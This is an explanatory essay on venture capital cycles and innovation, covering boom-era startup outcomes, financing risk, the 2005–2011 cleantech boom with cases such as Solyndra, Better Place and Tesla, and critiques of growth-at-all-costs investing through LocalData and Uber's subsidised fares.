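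### Startups from active and quiet markets

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) points out that a high failure rate does not prove the usual view that investors become careless in a boom and fund worse companies. Risky companies also fail often, but they differ from bad ones in how well the survivors do. Bad companies do badly even when they survive, while a few of the risky ones do extremely well.

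They studied 12,285 American startups that raised a first seed or Series A round between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. They classed a quarter as active if more startups raised a first round in it than was usual for that period. On average, 213 startups raised a first round in an active quarter and 95 in a quiet one.

| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups that failed | 32% | 18% |
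| Startups that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| *Among those that listed:* | | |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Average money raised beforehand | $51 million | $32 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups from active quarters failed nearly twice as often, but those that listed were worth nearly twice as much. A hundred startups from active quarters therefore produced listed companies worth about $3.8 billion, compared with $2.6 billion for a hundred from quiet quarters. They didn't produce more patents, though. The active group had ten listed companies with 6.5 patents each, or 65 in total, while the quiet group had thirteen with 5.4 each, or 70. Later inventors cited the patents from active quarters more often, but a boom seems to have raised the number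 of patents mainly by funding more startups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted patents only for companies that listed, so these figures leave out anything the failures invented.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that listed in the same year, because startups funded in a boom might have been worth more only because they listed while share prices were high. They also allowed for each company's industry, age, revenue and the money it had raised. The chance of failure was 20% for startups first funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) and 35% for those first funded in a fairly active one (the 75th), while the value of a company at listing was $54 million higher in the active quarter. When they excluded startups first funded from 1998 to 2000, the estimated effect on failure fell by more than half, but the effect on value barely changed. The internet bubble was therefore responsible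 for much of the extra failure, while the bigger successes also appeared in ordinary upswings.

The same investors made riskier choices when markets were active, especially if they were experienced. Less experienced investors had just as many extra failures, but their successes were not clearly larger, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the experienced firms made money from the riskier bets. These findings only partly fit the popular idea that fools rush in during a boom, because the experts also took bigger risks.

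Booms may happen because inventors have unusually risky ideas. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tried to separate this from the effect of money by using the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier, much as Gompers and Lerner had done. The effects on failure and value became larger, which suggests that abundant money changes what investors choose. The method would mislead if the optimism that helps buyout funds raise money also encouraged founders to try wilder ideas two years later, and that is difficult to rule out.

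In an MIT Sloan article, Rhodes-Kropf says that investors in hot markets fund everything they would have funded anyway and add more radical projects. But these projects came from a narrow range of industries. About a third of the 12,285 startups were in software and the internet and a fifth were in biotechnology and health care. Only 309, or 2.5%, made industrial goods and materials, the group that would include a company with a new way to make cement or steel.

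### Why a sound project can lose its funding

*Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011) offers an explanation of why investors become bolder in a boom. Financing risk, the danger of finding no investors for the next round, affects some projects far more than others.

Suppose Project A needs $5 million now and has a 10% chance of promising results. If the results are promising, it needs another $15 million and then earns $75 million, a gain of $60 million before subtracting the first $5 million. When a promising company is certain to raise the second round, the 10% chance of that gain is worth $6 million on average, so the project is worth $1 million after the first $5 million. If even a promising company has only a 70% chance of raising the second $15 million, the average gain falls to $4.2 million and the project loses $0.8 million on average. It breaks even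 when the chance of a second round is five in six, or about 83%.

Project B needs a single investment of $1 million for a 10% chance of earning $20 million. Its expected profit is also $1 million, and because it needs no later rounds, it doesn't depend on investors' mood next year. Both projects are worth funding in a confident market, but only Project B is worth funding in a nervous one, even though Project A's technology hasn't changed.

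Investors could protect Project A by handing over all $20 million at the start, but they would lose the chance to stop after bad results. If the managers spent the whole sum whatever the results, the project would lose $12.5 million on average. The results are bad nine times in ten, and if the company then spent more than about $1.1 million of the extra money before its investors intervened, the project would no longer be worth funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that providing all the money at the start costs most for the most innovative companies, because their investors gain most from being able to stop.

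Even a fund with plenty of cash may hesitate to pick up Project A cheaply in a downturn. An investor willing to supply all the money could do so, but most funds won't put $20 million into one early-stage company, so they depend on other investors to pay for the later rounds. If those investors stay away, a company with promising results may have to sell itself while it is running out of cash, and the buyer, knowing this, will offer less. The lower price justifies the first investor's hesitation, which gives other investors a reason to hesitate too, much as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they fear others will. In the model, scarce funding sustains itself only if there is some such penalty. Employees who leave a shaky company, or customers who put off buying from it, could have the same effect.

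Downturns hit long and costly projects first. A new battery or drug usually needs more funding rounds and larger sums than a phone app.

### What happens in a downturn

Howell and colleagues found that venture funds make about 30% fewer early-stage investments in recessions and invest 39% less money at that stage, while the number of late-stage deals barely changes. The entire early-stage decline is in companies that are new to the fund leading the round, because funds keep supporting companies they have already invested in. The share of deals in which the lead investor had previously invested in the company rises by 3.4 percentage points, about 15% above its usual level.

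Venture-backed patents also depend less on fundamental research in recessions, judging by how many academic papers they cite. They are normally twice as likely as other patents to be in the top 1% on this measure, but 1.6 times as likely in recessions. *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, the revised version of the paper, adds that investors in startup hubs move their early-stage money to companies closer to making a profit.

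A recession could also reduce investment because customers buy less. In that case, makers of consumer goods should lose more venture funding than biotechnology companies, whose products are years from sale. Howell and colleagues found that neither sector's share of deals changed much. During the 2020 pandemic, the weekly number of early-stage deals fell by 34% over the four months after March 4, while later-stage deals held up much better. The industries that lost the most venture funding were not the ones whose share prices fell furthest. This evidence suggests that a shortage of willing investors mattered more than a shortage of good companies, though the two always overlap somewhat.

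The internet bust also affected funding for medicine. Janeway and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Richard Townsend, who compared venture firms that had invested heavily in information technology with firms that had invested less. After the crash, the heavily exposed firms were more likely to stop funding their other companies, including biotechnology companies. The crash had no bearing on whether a drug worked, so for the companies that lost funding this way, the obstacle was a lack of money, even if some of their drugs would have failed later anyway.

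Finance has had a similar effect on older companies. Kerr and Nanda summarise a study of the Great Depression, when banks mostly lent locally and far more of them closed in some counties than in others. Companies in capital-intensive industries in the worst-hit counties moved from experimental inventions to small improvements. Patenting soon recovered, but decades later inventors still cited the 1930s patents from those counties less often. Yet one economic historian reckons the 1930s were the most innovative decade of the century, so bad local shocks to finance did not stop technology from advancing overall.

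### Whether bubbles are worth their cost

Some economists believe that bubbles leave society better off even when investors lose money. Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, argued in 2002 that speculators pay for the networks and experiments a new technology needs, and that most of the benefit comes after the crash. William Janeway, a venture investor and economist, makes a related case in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*. Under the financing-risk model, some worthwhile projects can raise money only when everyone expects the next round to be easy, which is a reason to take this view seriously. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that regulators should not always try to burst a bubble.

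The internet boom paid for a lot of research. Kerr and Nanda cite an estimate that privately financed research and development in the United States rose from 1.4% of national income in 1994 to 1.9%, then fell. In that estimate, changes in how easily young, listed high-technology companies could raise money explain about three-quarters of the rise and fall.

Fibre-optic cable is the most familiar example of something useful that a bubble left behind. Telecommunications companies buried far more of it in the late 1990s than their customers needed, and several went bankrupt, but later owners could use the cable cheaply. The companies had paid for it largely with bonds and listed shares, so the cable is better evidence of the benefits of speculation in general than of venture capital.

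Critics reply that much of the waste was avoidable. Lerner's *Boom and Bust in the Venture Capital Industry*, written during the bust, argued that venture capital does much less for innovation when too much money goes into a few sectors. Gompers and Lerner (2003) made the same argument in *Short-Term America Revisited?*. Both works also argued that many of the fears about the downturn were overstated. Society loses little when the last dollars of a boom disappear if those dollars were achieving little. The working-paper version warned governments that putting public money into sectors that already had too much may add "fuel to the fire", as quoted in SSTI's *Short Term America Revisited*.

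Some of the waste would probably have happened without any venture capital. Janeway and colleagues cite research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, that reached the market long before there was a venture industry. Companies rushed in to make them, and most then dropped out. Nobody knew which version customers would want, and the companies that failed helped to find out. This is a fair defence of funding several online grocers in 1999, but a weaker defence of funding a tenth. A study of 58 technologies over 150 years found that only some of them produced a speculative bubble, so an important technology can spread without one.

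Workers also bear some of the losses, and they cannot spread their risk over many companies. In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2025) followed more than 700,000 graduates who worked at American startups between 2003 and 2018. When venture funding in a local industry doubled, startup employment there rose by 39%, but departures rose by 44%. Scientists and engineers who joined during a boom had fallen about nine months behind in seniority five years later. Managers and business staff fell behind much less, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere. Bai also cites research finding that skilled workers who joined the technology sector in the late 1990s earned less in the long run.

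The evidence supports a limited version of the case for bubbles. Abundant money leads good investors to back more adventurous companies, and some of those companies become very valuable. But Project A needs a second round, and a bubble creates the expectation of one without guaranteeing it. A company that raised its first $5 million in 1999 on that expectation could have had excellent results by 2001 and still found nobody to fund the next step. What survives the failure depends on what the company was making. Buried cable still works when its owner goes bankrupt, but much of the knowledge about a half-developed drug or battery is in the heads of employees, who then have to find other jobs.

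## The first clean-energy boom, 2005 to 2011

A few years after the internet bust, venture investors turned to clean energy. In 2007 John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner Perkins who had backed Google and Amazon early, told a conference that going green was "bigger than the Internet". Cleantech startups, whose products cut emissions, raised $1.75 billion in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008, according to Gaddy and colleagues. Clean Energy Trust, an organisation that supports energy startups, counted 16 companies that raised a first round in 2006 and over 100 in 2008.

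Investing in clean energy looked sensible at the time. US petrol prices had roughly quadrupled in ten years, and Goldman Sachs was forecasting oil at $200 a barrel. Germany paid generous subsidies for solar power, and Congress had passed tax credits for renewables in 2005. First Solar went public in late 2006 at a value of about $1 billion. Investors also expected the United States to cap carbon emissions, which would put a price on them.

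By the end of 2011, the financial crisis had made it hard to borrow for factories, fracking had made natural gas cheap, Chinese manufacturers had flooded the market with solar panels, and the carbon bill had failed in the Senate. Almost all of the 150 renewable energy startups founded in Silicon Valley over the previous decade had closed or were close to it. Because so much went wrong at once, it is hard to say what caused investors' losses, and the two most detailed studies of the boom disagree.

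### Solyndra and Better Place

Solyndra, in California, made solar panels out of glass tubes coated with a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, instead of the usual flat silicon. Kenney and Hargadon, in *Venture Capital and Clean Technology*, put its private funding at nearly $1 billion. In September 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for a new factory. Two years later Solyndra laid off 1,100 people and filed for bankruptcy, and taxpayers lost more than $500 million.

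The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) concluded after a four-year investigation that Solyndra officials had given the department misleading information and that the department had missed chances to notice. Solyndra had claimed $2.2 billion in orders, but the true figure was at least $700 million lower, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015).

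Solyndra had plenty of money, and the global solar panel market grew 139% between 2009 and 2010, according to a figure that Kenney and Hargadon cite. But customers bought silicon panels, which established manufacturers could make cheaply and in huge numbers with methods borrowed from the semiconductor industry.

Better Place tried to solve a different problem, the short range of electric cars. Drivers would charge at home, and on long trips they would swap the empty battery for a full one at a station within minutes. Federman (2013), in *Trailblazing Israeli electric car company to close*, reports that the company raised about $850 million and built several dozen stations across Israel. Much of the money came from outside venture capital, with backers including General Electric, the bank HSBC and the European Investment Bank. The founder, Shai Agassi, had promised 5,000 cars on Israeli roads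 by the end of 2011, but there were only about 1,000 when the company shut down in May 2013.

The car cost about $32,000, the same as comparable sedans, and customers then paid $300 to $500 or more a month to drive it. The Jerusalem Post's *The rise and fall of Shai Agassi's electric car start-up* reports another explanation from the writer Brian Blum. Many Israelis got cars of that size from their employers with free petrol, so they had nothing to gain by switching, and another $850 million in funding would not have changed that.

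### What the first investors got back

Gaddy and colleagues wanted to know how the whole class of startups had done, not just the famous failures. They took every cleantech, software and medical company in Crunchbase, a public database, with a disclosed Series A round between 2006 and 2011, and followed each one until the end of 2014. They estimated the Series A investors' return multiple for each company, assuming those investors still owned 12% of it at its exit.

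Tesla illustrates the calculation, although its first round was too early for the sample. The company raised a $7.5 million Series A in 2004 and was worth $1.6 billion when it went public in 2010. A 12% stake was then worth $192 million, about 26 times the $7.5 million invested.

About 90% of the companies had neither exited nor closed, which made them harder to score. Gaddy and colleagues counted a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or a new funding round, and left it out if it had raised money more recently. If a company's sale price was undisclosed, they assumed that investors just got their money back, which is probably generous because investors like to advertise good sales.

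| Type of cleantech company | Examples | Returned per dollar of Series A money |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals and processes | Solyndra, biofuel makers | about 17 cents |
| Existing hardware combined in new ways | Better Place | 5 cents |
| Software, and devices built around it | Nest, Opower | about $3.50 |
| Finance for projects such as solar farms | | 25 cents |
| Other, such as recycling and energy audits | | 20 cents |

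The first two types together lost their Series A investors more than $1.1 billion. Over 90% of the cleantech companies first funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment. Companies funded in 2010 returned an average of 45% a year, but only because of Nest, a maker of smart thermostats that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Without Nest, the return was minus 23%.

The most often quoted total also comes from Gaddy and colleagues, who report that venture firms put over $25 billion into cleantech from 2006 to 2011 and got less than half of it back. That total covers every stage of investment, while the multiples in the table cover only Series A, so the return of five cents on the dollar can't be applied to the billions invested in later rounds.

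The 12% assumption makes little difference. At 8% or 16%, the software multiple would be roughly 2.3 or 4.7, and investors in new materials would still have lost about four-fifths of their money or more. The three-year rule and the 2014 cut-off are more serious problems because they count slow companies as failures, and whether these companies failed or were just slow is part of the dispute. Doerr writes in *Speed and Scale* that Kleiner Perkins' surviving cleantech companies began to pay off in 2019, and that the firm's $1 billion had become $3 billion. In Cipher News' *Looking back to move ahead*, Vinod Khosla, another well-known investor of the period, denies that the boom was a bust and points to the battery maker QuantumScape and the carbon-recycling company LanzaTech, both still operating.

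Doerr and Khosla are describing their own records, and both also had expensive failures. If the money Doerr describes took about twelve years to triple, it grew by less than 10% a year, a poor return for a fund that is supposed to pay its investors back within ten years.

By the end of 2018, according to Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics 4Q18* (2019), private funds had invested $41.6 billion in clean-technology companies, received $29.8 billion back and still held shares worth $22.2 billion, a return of 5.9% a year before fees. Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics 2Q25* (2025) gives 9.1% for investments made from 2000 to 2023. These figures include buyout and infrastructure funds and many years outside the boom. Cleantech Open, summarising the 2018 data, says that money invested between 2005 and 2009 did badly and that later money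 did better. The evidence therefore shows real losses in the boom years, but it doesn't support the claim that cleantech as a whole lost half its investors' money.

### The case that venture capital was the wrong model

Gaddy and colleagues accept that cheap gas, the credit crunch and Chinese panels did damage, but they argue that most of the companies failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the economy. A new solar material takes longer to perfect than the three to five years investors like to wait. The company may have to build a factory costing hundreds of millions of dollars before it knows whether the technology works at scale. Then it has to sell a commodity at tiny margins, which leaves little to spend on further research.

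Kenney and Hargadon had already made a similar argument. By their figures, developing a new biofuel process might cost $25 million, and the first production plant another $250 million. Each further plant costs about the same, so the company's value can't greatly exceed the money invested in it, as a software company's can. They also point out that the solar companies that listed successfully in those years were old. SunPower dated from 1984 and First Solar from 1990, so a fund that had invested at the start would have had to close long before the listing.

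Drug startups are also slow and expensive to develop, but venture investors do well from them. Gaddy and colleagues attribute this to the companies that buy the startups. A large pharmaceutical firm will often buy a startup whose drug has passed an important trial but is years from approval, so the investors get their money out and the buyer pays for the remaining development. Among potential buyers of cleantech startups, Shell stopped investing in wind and solar in 2009, and BP left the solar business in 2011. About 6% of medical startups in the sample ended in a favourable acquisition, compared with fewer than 4% of cleantech startups. That gap seems too small to support the explanation by itself, although the prices paid also matter.

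### The case that there were too few customers

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, also used Crunchbase, but with a much larger sample of 149,358 American companies founded between 2000 and 2020. About 5,000 were in clean energy, 270 made electric vehicles or related products, and the rest were in biotechnology or information and communications technology (ICT). They collected the data in 2021, so they could see what happened to many companies after Gaddy and colleagues' data ended.

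They began with the claim that energy companies need too much capital. Among companies that raised a Series A and eventually exited, those making energy hardware and other non-digital products raised an average of $94 million after that round, compared with $80 million for biotechnology companies. Digital energy companies, which make products such as smart sensors and battery software, raised an average of $50 million, the same as ICT companies. Venture capital works well enough in biotechnology, so needing $94 million can't by itself make a company unsuitable for it.

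This is a fair point against a simple version of the wrong-model argument, but Gaddy and colleagues had already made it, which is why they turned to acquirers. The averages also leave out companies that never exited, so a startup that needed $300 million for a factory and couldn't raise it isn't counted in the $94 million.

The digital companies are better evidence on whether factories and long development times were the problem, because they had neither. Those that raised a Series A up to 2013 were about as likely to exit as companies in biotechnology or ICT, but the exit rate of those funded after 2014 fell to the low level of other clean-energy companies. As investors noticed, the share of digital energy startups raising a Series A fell from about 25% of those founded in 2011 to little more than 5% of those founded in 2016 and 2017. The return of $3.50 per dollar that Gaddy and colleagues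 found for energy software seems to have come from a few good years and a few good companies.

Van den Heuvel and Popp then looked for signs that investors were passing up good companies. If money for energy startups were scarce, investors would fund only the best ones, and those should outperform the rest by a wider margin than in an industry where money is plentiful. The researchers measured this margin as the difference in the chance of an exit between startups that had raised a Series A and those that hadn't, controlling for founding year and state.

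| Extra chance of an exit for startups with a Series A, in percentage points | Founded 2003–2009 | Founded 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| ICT | 42 | 36 |
| Biotechnology | 21 | 36 |
| Digital energy | 44 | 12* |
| Other clean energy | 11 | 3* |
| Electric vehicles | 25* | 23* |

*\*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

Outside digital energy, venture-backed clean-energy companies did only slightly better than unbacked ones, and the advantage almost disappeared after 2010. Van den Heuvel and Popp conclude that investors were not "leaving money on the table". Digital energy companies in the boom years were an exception, with venture-backed ones outperforming unbacked ones by the same margin as in ICT.

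The test is clever, but it is more informative about first rounds than later ones. Project A, the made-up company from the financing-risk model, needed $5 million and then another $15 million. If nobody will supply the $15 million, a company that raised its Series A has no better chance of an exit than one that never did. So one would also expect a small margin if companies could raise enough early money but not enough to build a first factory. The measure also counts a sale at a loss as an exit. Van den Heuvel and Popp acknowledge that they can't rule out a shortage of finance, but they argue that there is no sign of one large enough to explain the bust.

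### A Senate seat in Massachusetts

Their most direct evidence that demand matters comes from a surprise election result. In 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The Democrats needed 60 votes in the Senate to stop the Republicans from blocking it. Senator Ted Kennedy of Massachusetts died that August, and in January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won his seat. The bill's chances collapsed, and with them the prospect that a price on carbon would push customers towards clean energy.

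Van den Heuvel and Popp compared startups that raised their first Series A in the nine months before the election with those that did so in the nine months after. Clean energy's share fell from 4.9% to 3.7%, a drop of about a quarter. The election did not make solar technology any worse, so if investors backed fewer clean-energy startups afterwards, it was probably because they expected fewer sales.

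They also expected investors to become choosier, so that companies funded after Brown's win would do better than those funded just before it. To allow for changes in the wider economy, they compared the difference with the change among ICT startups over the same months. With a window of six months on each side, clean-energy startups funded before the election were 41 percentage points less likely to raise a Series B or C than those funded after it, and 9 points less likely to return at least five times the Series A investment. With nine months on each side, the gap in later funding shrank to 25 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the gap in fivefold returns was 11 points. There was no clear difference in the chance of an exit.

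These numbers come from about 35 clean-energy companies. Eleven of them exited, and the researchers knew the value of only three exits. The fall from 4.9% to 3.7% probably amounts to a handful of deals. The Copenhagen climate summit had also failed in December 2009, and the comparison with ICT can't control for anything that affected only energy companies, such as falling panel prices. The direction of the effect is believable, since investors who expect a carbon price should behave differently from those who don't, but its size is very uncertain.

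Even at face value, a fall of a quarter explains only part of the bust. Clean energy's share of all venture rounds fell much further, from more than 8% in 2008 to about 3% between 2016 and 2020.

Van den Heuvel and Popp also found that clean-energy startups were less likely to produce very large returns than startups in ICT or biotechnology. Only 1.6% of those with a Series A returned ten times the money or more, compared with 2.1% in ICT and 2.6% in biotechnology. The best of them, Opower, whose software helps utilities persuade customers to use less energy, returned 56 times. Thirty-six ICT companies and three in biotechnology returned more than 100 times. Venture funds depend on a few extreme winners, so this gap at the top matters more than the gap in averages. The researchers attribute it to the product. Electricity from a solar farm is identical to electricity from a coal plant, so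 no company can charge extra for it, and few clean-energy companies have the patents of a drug maker or the network effects of a social media site. The researchers concede that a carbon price would raise average returns without changing this.

### Patient money or a carbon price

The two diagnoses lead to different advice. If energy startups fail because venture funds are impatient and too small, they need investors who can wait. Gaddy and colleagues looked to rich individuals such as Bill Gates, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, and large companies that might buy startups partway through their development. They also wanted the government to fund more research and demonstration plants. But patience will only delay investors' losses if the startups fail because customers won't pay for cleaner products. Van den Heuvel and Popp would therefore start with a carbon tax or tradable permits,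 and only then use public money for the companies that private investors still avoid. They add that early public grants helped startups reach a Series A but did not make them more likely to succeed afterwards.

A simplified example shows why it might matter whether the investment or the carbon tax comes first. A startup makes a carbon-neutral fuel for $4.00 a gallon in its pilot plant, and a full-sized plant would cut that to $3.20. Petrol costs $2.50. If a patient investor pays for the full-sized plant, the fuel still costs 70 cents more than petrol. If instead the government charges $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, petrol goes up by about 90 cents to $3.40, and the pilot plant's fuel still costs 60 cents more. With both the full-sized plant and the tax, the startup undercuts petrol by 20 cents. The tax would also give an ordinary investor a reason to pay for the plant, but building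 the plant would not bring about the tax.

So van den Heuvel and Popp's order looks right for products that need only a modest push. If the full-sized plant cost $2 billion, few venture funds could pay for it even with the tax in place, and the case for other investors would be as strong as Gaddy and colleagues say. Doerr himself drew a lesson about demand from the boom. "People will not pay a premium for an equivalent green product," he said in a conversation with Khosla at the Breakthrough Energy Summit in Seattle, according to Cipher News.

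Solyndra fits neither diagnosis neatly. Its government-backed loan was patient money of a sort, and German subsidies had already created something like the demand a carbon price is meant to create. A higher carbon price would have increased sales of solar panels, but the additional panels might well have been Chinese. Kenney and Hargadon had warned that public money can do harm when it pushes a company to grow at the speed venture investors want before its costs are low enough.

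### What the boom left behind

The largest success by far is Tesla. Van den Heuvel and Popp estimate that its 2010 listing gave Series A investors roughly 20 times their money, a little less than Gaddy and colleagues' figure. In a summary for a general audience, van den Heuvel and Popp note that Tesla's value has since multiplied several hundredfold. Most of that gain went to people who held the shares after the listing. Unlike a seller of electricity, Tesla had a product that drivers could tell from its competitors' and would pay more for.

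Tesla is a less clear success for venture funds. Elon Musk personally supplied $6.5 million of the $7.5 million Series A. Kleiner Perkins could have backed Tesla in about 2007 but chose Fisker, a rival electric carmaker, partly because experienced car executives ran it. Fisker sold fewer than 2,000 of its $100,000 cars. Electric cars would probably have arrived without any of these startups, since Nissan had sold more than 62,000 of its electric Leaf by May 2013, the month Better Place closed. Tesla showed that people would pay $70,000 for an electric car. It may also have brought electric cars to market sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

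Doerr estimates that the price of solar and wind power fell 90% over about fifteen years. Much of the fall in solar came from manufacturers of ordinary silicon panels, whose competition drove Solyndra and its fellow thin-film startups out of business. The cheaper panels were good news for the climate. Kenney and Hargadon describe how the Danish wind industry grew without venture capital, from small firms that improved their turbines as customers used them.

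## Uber, LocalData and the argument that the model favours speculative ventures

The Danish turbine makers started small and improved their product over many years. In *World Eaters* (2025), Catherine Bracy argues that American venture capital leaves too little room for companies like them. Bracy runs TechEquity, a California group that campaigns on housing and working conditions.

Bracy's argument in *Why Venture Capital is Failing at Innovation* begins with the power law. Fund managers need one enormous success but can't tell beforehand which company it will be, so they push every company to grow as if it were the one. She says this pressure adds risks, because companies enter a second market too soon, ship unfinished products or ignore regulations. Some sound companies collapse as a result, and others never raise money because they could only be modest successes. In *An Excerpt from World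 Eaters*, Bracy goes further and claims that venture capital has also crowded out the kinds of funding that would have suited such companies, and so has "killed more value than it has created".

Bracy credits venture capital with Genentech's mass-produced insulin, Google's search engine and Moderna's Covid vaccine, but she objects to a change in how funds invest. She told Hendrix (2025), in *How Venture Capital Warps the World*, that early investors backed breakthroughs and the lopsided returns followed, but that some time in the 1990s or 2000s funds began with the returns they wanted and chose investments to match. In The Ink's *How venture capital broke America* (2025), she blames Wall Street and other institutional money for the change. That explanation fits the dates badly, since pension funds already supplied over half of new venture money in 1986, when hardware was still the largest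 category of investment.

Kerr and colleagues' work on startup returns and partners' scores provides good data for the first step of the argument. There is less evidence that funds push every company to grow. More than three-quarters of the companies that went public in 2017 had lost money over the previous year, which fits Bracy's account. But drug developers often go public years before they have anything to sell, and the figure doesn't show who chose growth over profit.

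Sebastian Mallaby, a defender of the industry who wrote *The Power Law* (2022), a history of venture capital, gives the argument some support. He told Kalyanpur in an interview about cases in which a founder was tempted to sell the company and the investor preferred to hold out for a bigger exit. However, many funds now supervise their startups too lightly to force decisions on them, and Mallaby thinks founders have gained power over investors because cloud computing made companies cheaper to start. Still, a founder who wants a Series B knows what the next fund will be looking for, so a company may chase growth without anybody ordering it to.

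### LocalData

In 2012 Code for America, a nonprofit that places technologists in city governments, sent Alicia Rouault, Prashant Singh and Matt Hampel to Detroit, where they built a tool that community groups could use to record the condition of each lot in a neighbourhood. According to an article posted by Friedman Real Estate, one group surveyed 1,600 lots with 20 volunteers in about six days' work, and its real estate manager said the tool had cut the time by as much as 75%. Nieman Lab reported that the Knight Foundation then gave the three founders $300,000 to launch the service in New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Boston.

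According to Bracy, LocalData became a profitable, growing business that helped cities raise revenue and prevent blight. Its investors did not think it could be worth a billion dollars, so they pressed the founders to enter a different market. *World Eaters* (2024), Publishers Weekly's review of Bracy's book, adds that the new product was for the real estate industry and never caught on. LocalData shut down. Rouault was back at Code for America in 2015, according to Code for America's *Alicia Rouault*.

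A rough calculation shows why the investors were unhappy. Hampel told cities that a subscription would spare them from spending $5 million on a system they might not like, so the product was attractive partly because it was cheap. If a thousand cities had each paid $20,000 a year, LocalData would have had revenue of $20 million and, at five times revenue, a value of $100 million. A 12% stake would have brought in $12 million, but the example fund at the start needed $580 million from its best company. The investors' advice made sense for their fund, even if it was bad for the company and the cities.

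LocalData is the best example of Bracy's argument because the obstacle was not a shortage of money or customers. But it is only one company, and the cases a critic happens to know are not a random sample. Bracy may have known the story because she used to be a senior director at Code for America. The founders might also have struggled on their own, selling to city governments one at a time. Testing this part of the argument properly would require comparing a large group of profitable startups that took venture money with a similar group that did not. The high failure rate of venture-backed startups is not enough, because it includes both companies that growth destroyed and companies that were never going to work.

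### Uber's losses and its cheap fares

Uber is a different case, because growth at any price produced a giant. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) traces its history. Uber began in San Francisco as a way to order a chauffeured car at one and a half times the price of a taxi. Another startup, Sidecar, had the idea of letting people carry passengers in their own cars, and Lyft made it popular. Uber's managers asked the city's regulators to shut both rivals down. When the city did nothing, Uber copied their service.

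By the time it went public in 2019, Uber had raised about $24 billion from private investors, roughly as much as all cleantech startups raised from venture firms between 2006 and 2011. It spent heavily on bonuses for drivers and discounts for riders. In 2014 it advertised that it had just cut fares for UberX, its basic service, by 25%, to half the price of a taxi. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of the combined taxi and app market rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020.

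Uber's yearly operating loss grew from $644 million in 2014 to a peak of $4.1 billion in 2017, and its losses from 2014 to 2018 total about $12 billion. Some of the losses came from developing self-driving cars rather than from cheap rides. Uber spent more than $2.5 billion on that project before abandoning it.

The price of a trip with Uber or Lyft rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. Wansley and Weinstein take this as a sign that the subsidies were ending. CNBC, which reported the figure, blamed a shortage of drivers, and the period includes the first year of the pandemic, so the end of the subsidies probably explains only part of the rise.

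Uber lost $1.8 billion on its operations in 2022 and made $1.1 billion in 2023, twelve years after its Series A. It was still profitable in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating profit of $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

### Selling the shares before the profits arrive

Predatory pricing is the old strategy of charging less than a product costs in order to drive out rivals. Many economists used to doubt that it made sense, because the company doing it has the most customers and so loses the most money, and its rivals can return when it raises prices to make the money back. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning, and in 1993 ruled that anyone suing over predatory prices must show that the company had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses. Plaintiffs have found that almost impossible.

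Wansley and Weinstein, who teach at Cardozo School of Law in New York, argue that the economists' objection does not apply to venture capital. A startup's early investors can profit even if the company never recovers its losses, as long as they sell their shares to someone who believes that it might. They call this venture predation.

Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a ride-hailing startup. Later investors pay $500 million for 40%, which reduces the fund's share to 12%. The company charges $8 for each ride, which costs it $10 to provide. After 250 million rides, the company has used up the $500 million, and its local rivals have left the market. Investors now see a one-in-four chance that the company can raise its fares and keep its customers, in which case it will be worth $10 billion. If it can't, new rivals will appear and the company will be worth $400 million. Weighted by their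 chances, these outcomes average $2.8 billion, so the fund sells its 12% for $336 million, almost 34 times what it paid.

Then new rivals appear. The company is worth $400 million, less than the $510 million that investors put into it. Whoever bought the fund's shares has lost $288 million, but the fund keeps its gain. Riders received $500 million in cheap travel, and the local taxi firms are still closed.

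The buyers in this example paid a fair price for a gamble and lost. It is more troubling when buyers misjudge the odds. If the true chance of a $10 billion monopoly is one in a hundred, the company is worth only $496 million on average, so spending $510 million to build it loses money on average. The fund can still sell for $336 million if buyers believe the chance is one in four. The theory is therefore most worrying when later investors are too hopeful, and one might expect them to learn. Wansley and Weinstein reply that private companies don't have to publish accounts, so outsiders can easily mistake a subsidy for a cheaper way of doing business. They add that a monopoly is so valuable that even a small chance of one can justify a high price.

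Benchmark, the venture firm that led Uber's Series A, made far more than the fund in the example. It invested $9 million in 2011, sold $900 million of its shares privately in 2018, and had made about $5.8 billion in total by the listing, more than 600 times its investment. Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of shares around the time of Benchmark's sale. Uber listed at a value of $82.4 billion and ended its first day at $69.7 billion, below the $76 billion at which private investors had last valued it.

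The rest of the theory depends on Uber's intentions. Any service that connects two groups has to attract both at once, because neither will join without the other, so paying people to join is a normal way to start. Wansley and Weinstein accept this, but they argue that Uber kept paying long after it had enough riders and drivers. Uber also created fake accounts on Lyft to learn what nearby drivers were earning, and wrote software to identify drivers who worked for both companies so that it could offer them bonuses. This is good evidence that Uber wanted to take drivers from Lyft, but weaker evidence that it expected to drive Lyft out of business, because Lyft was itself losing nearly $1 billion a year on subsidies and other costs.

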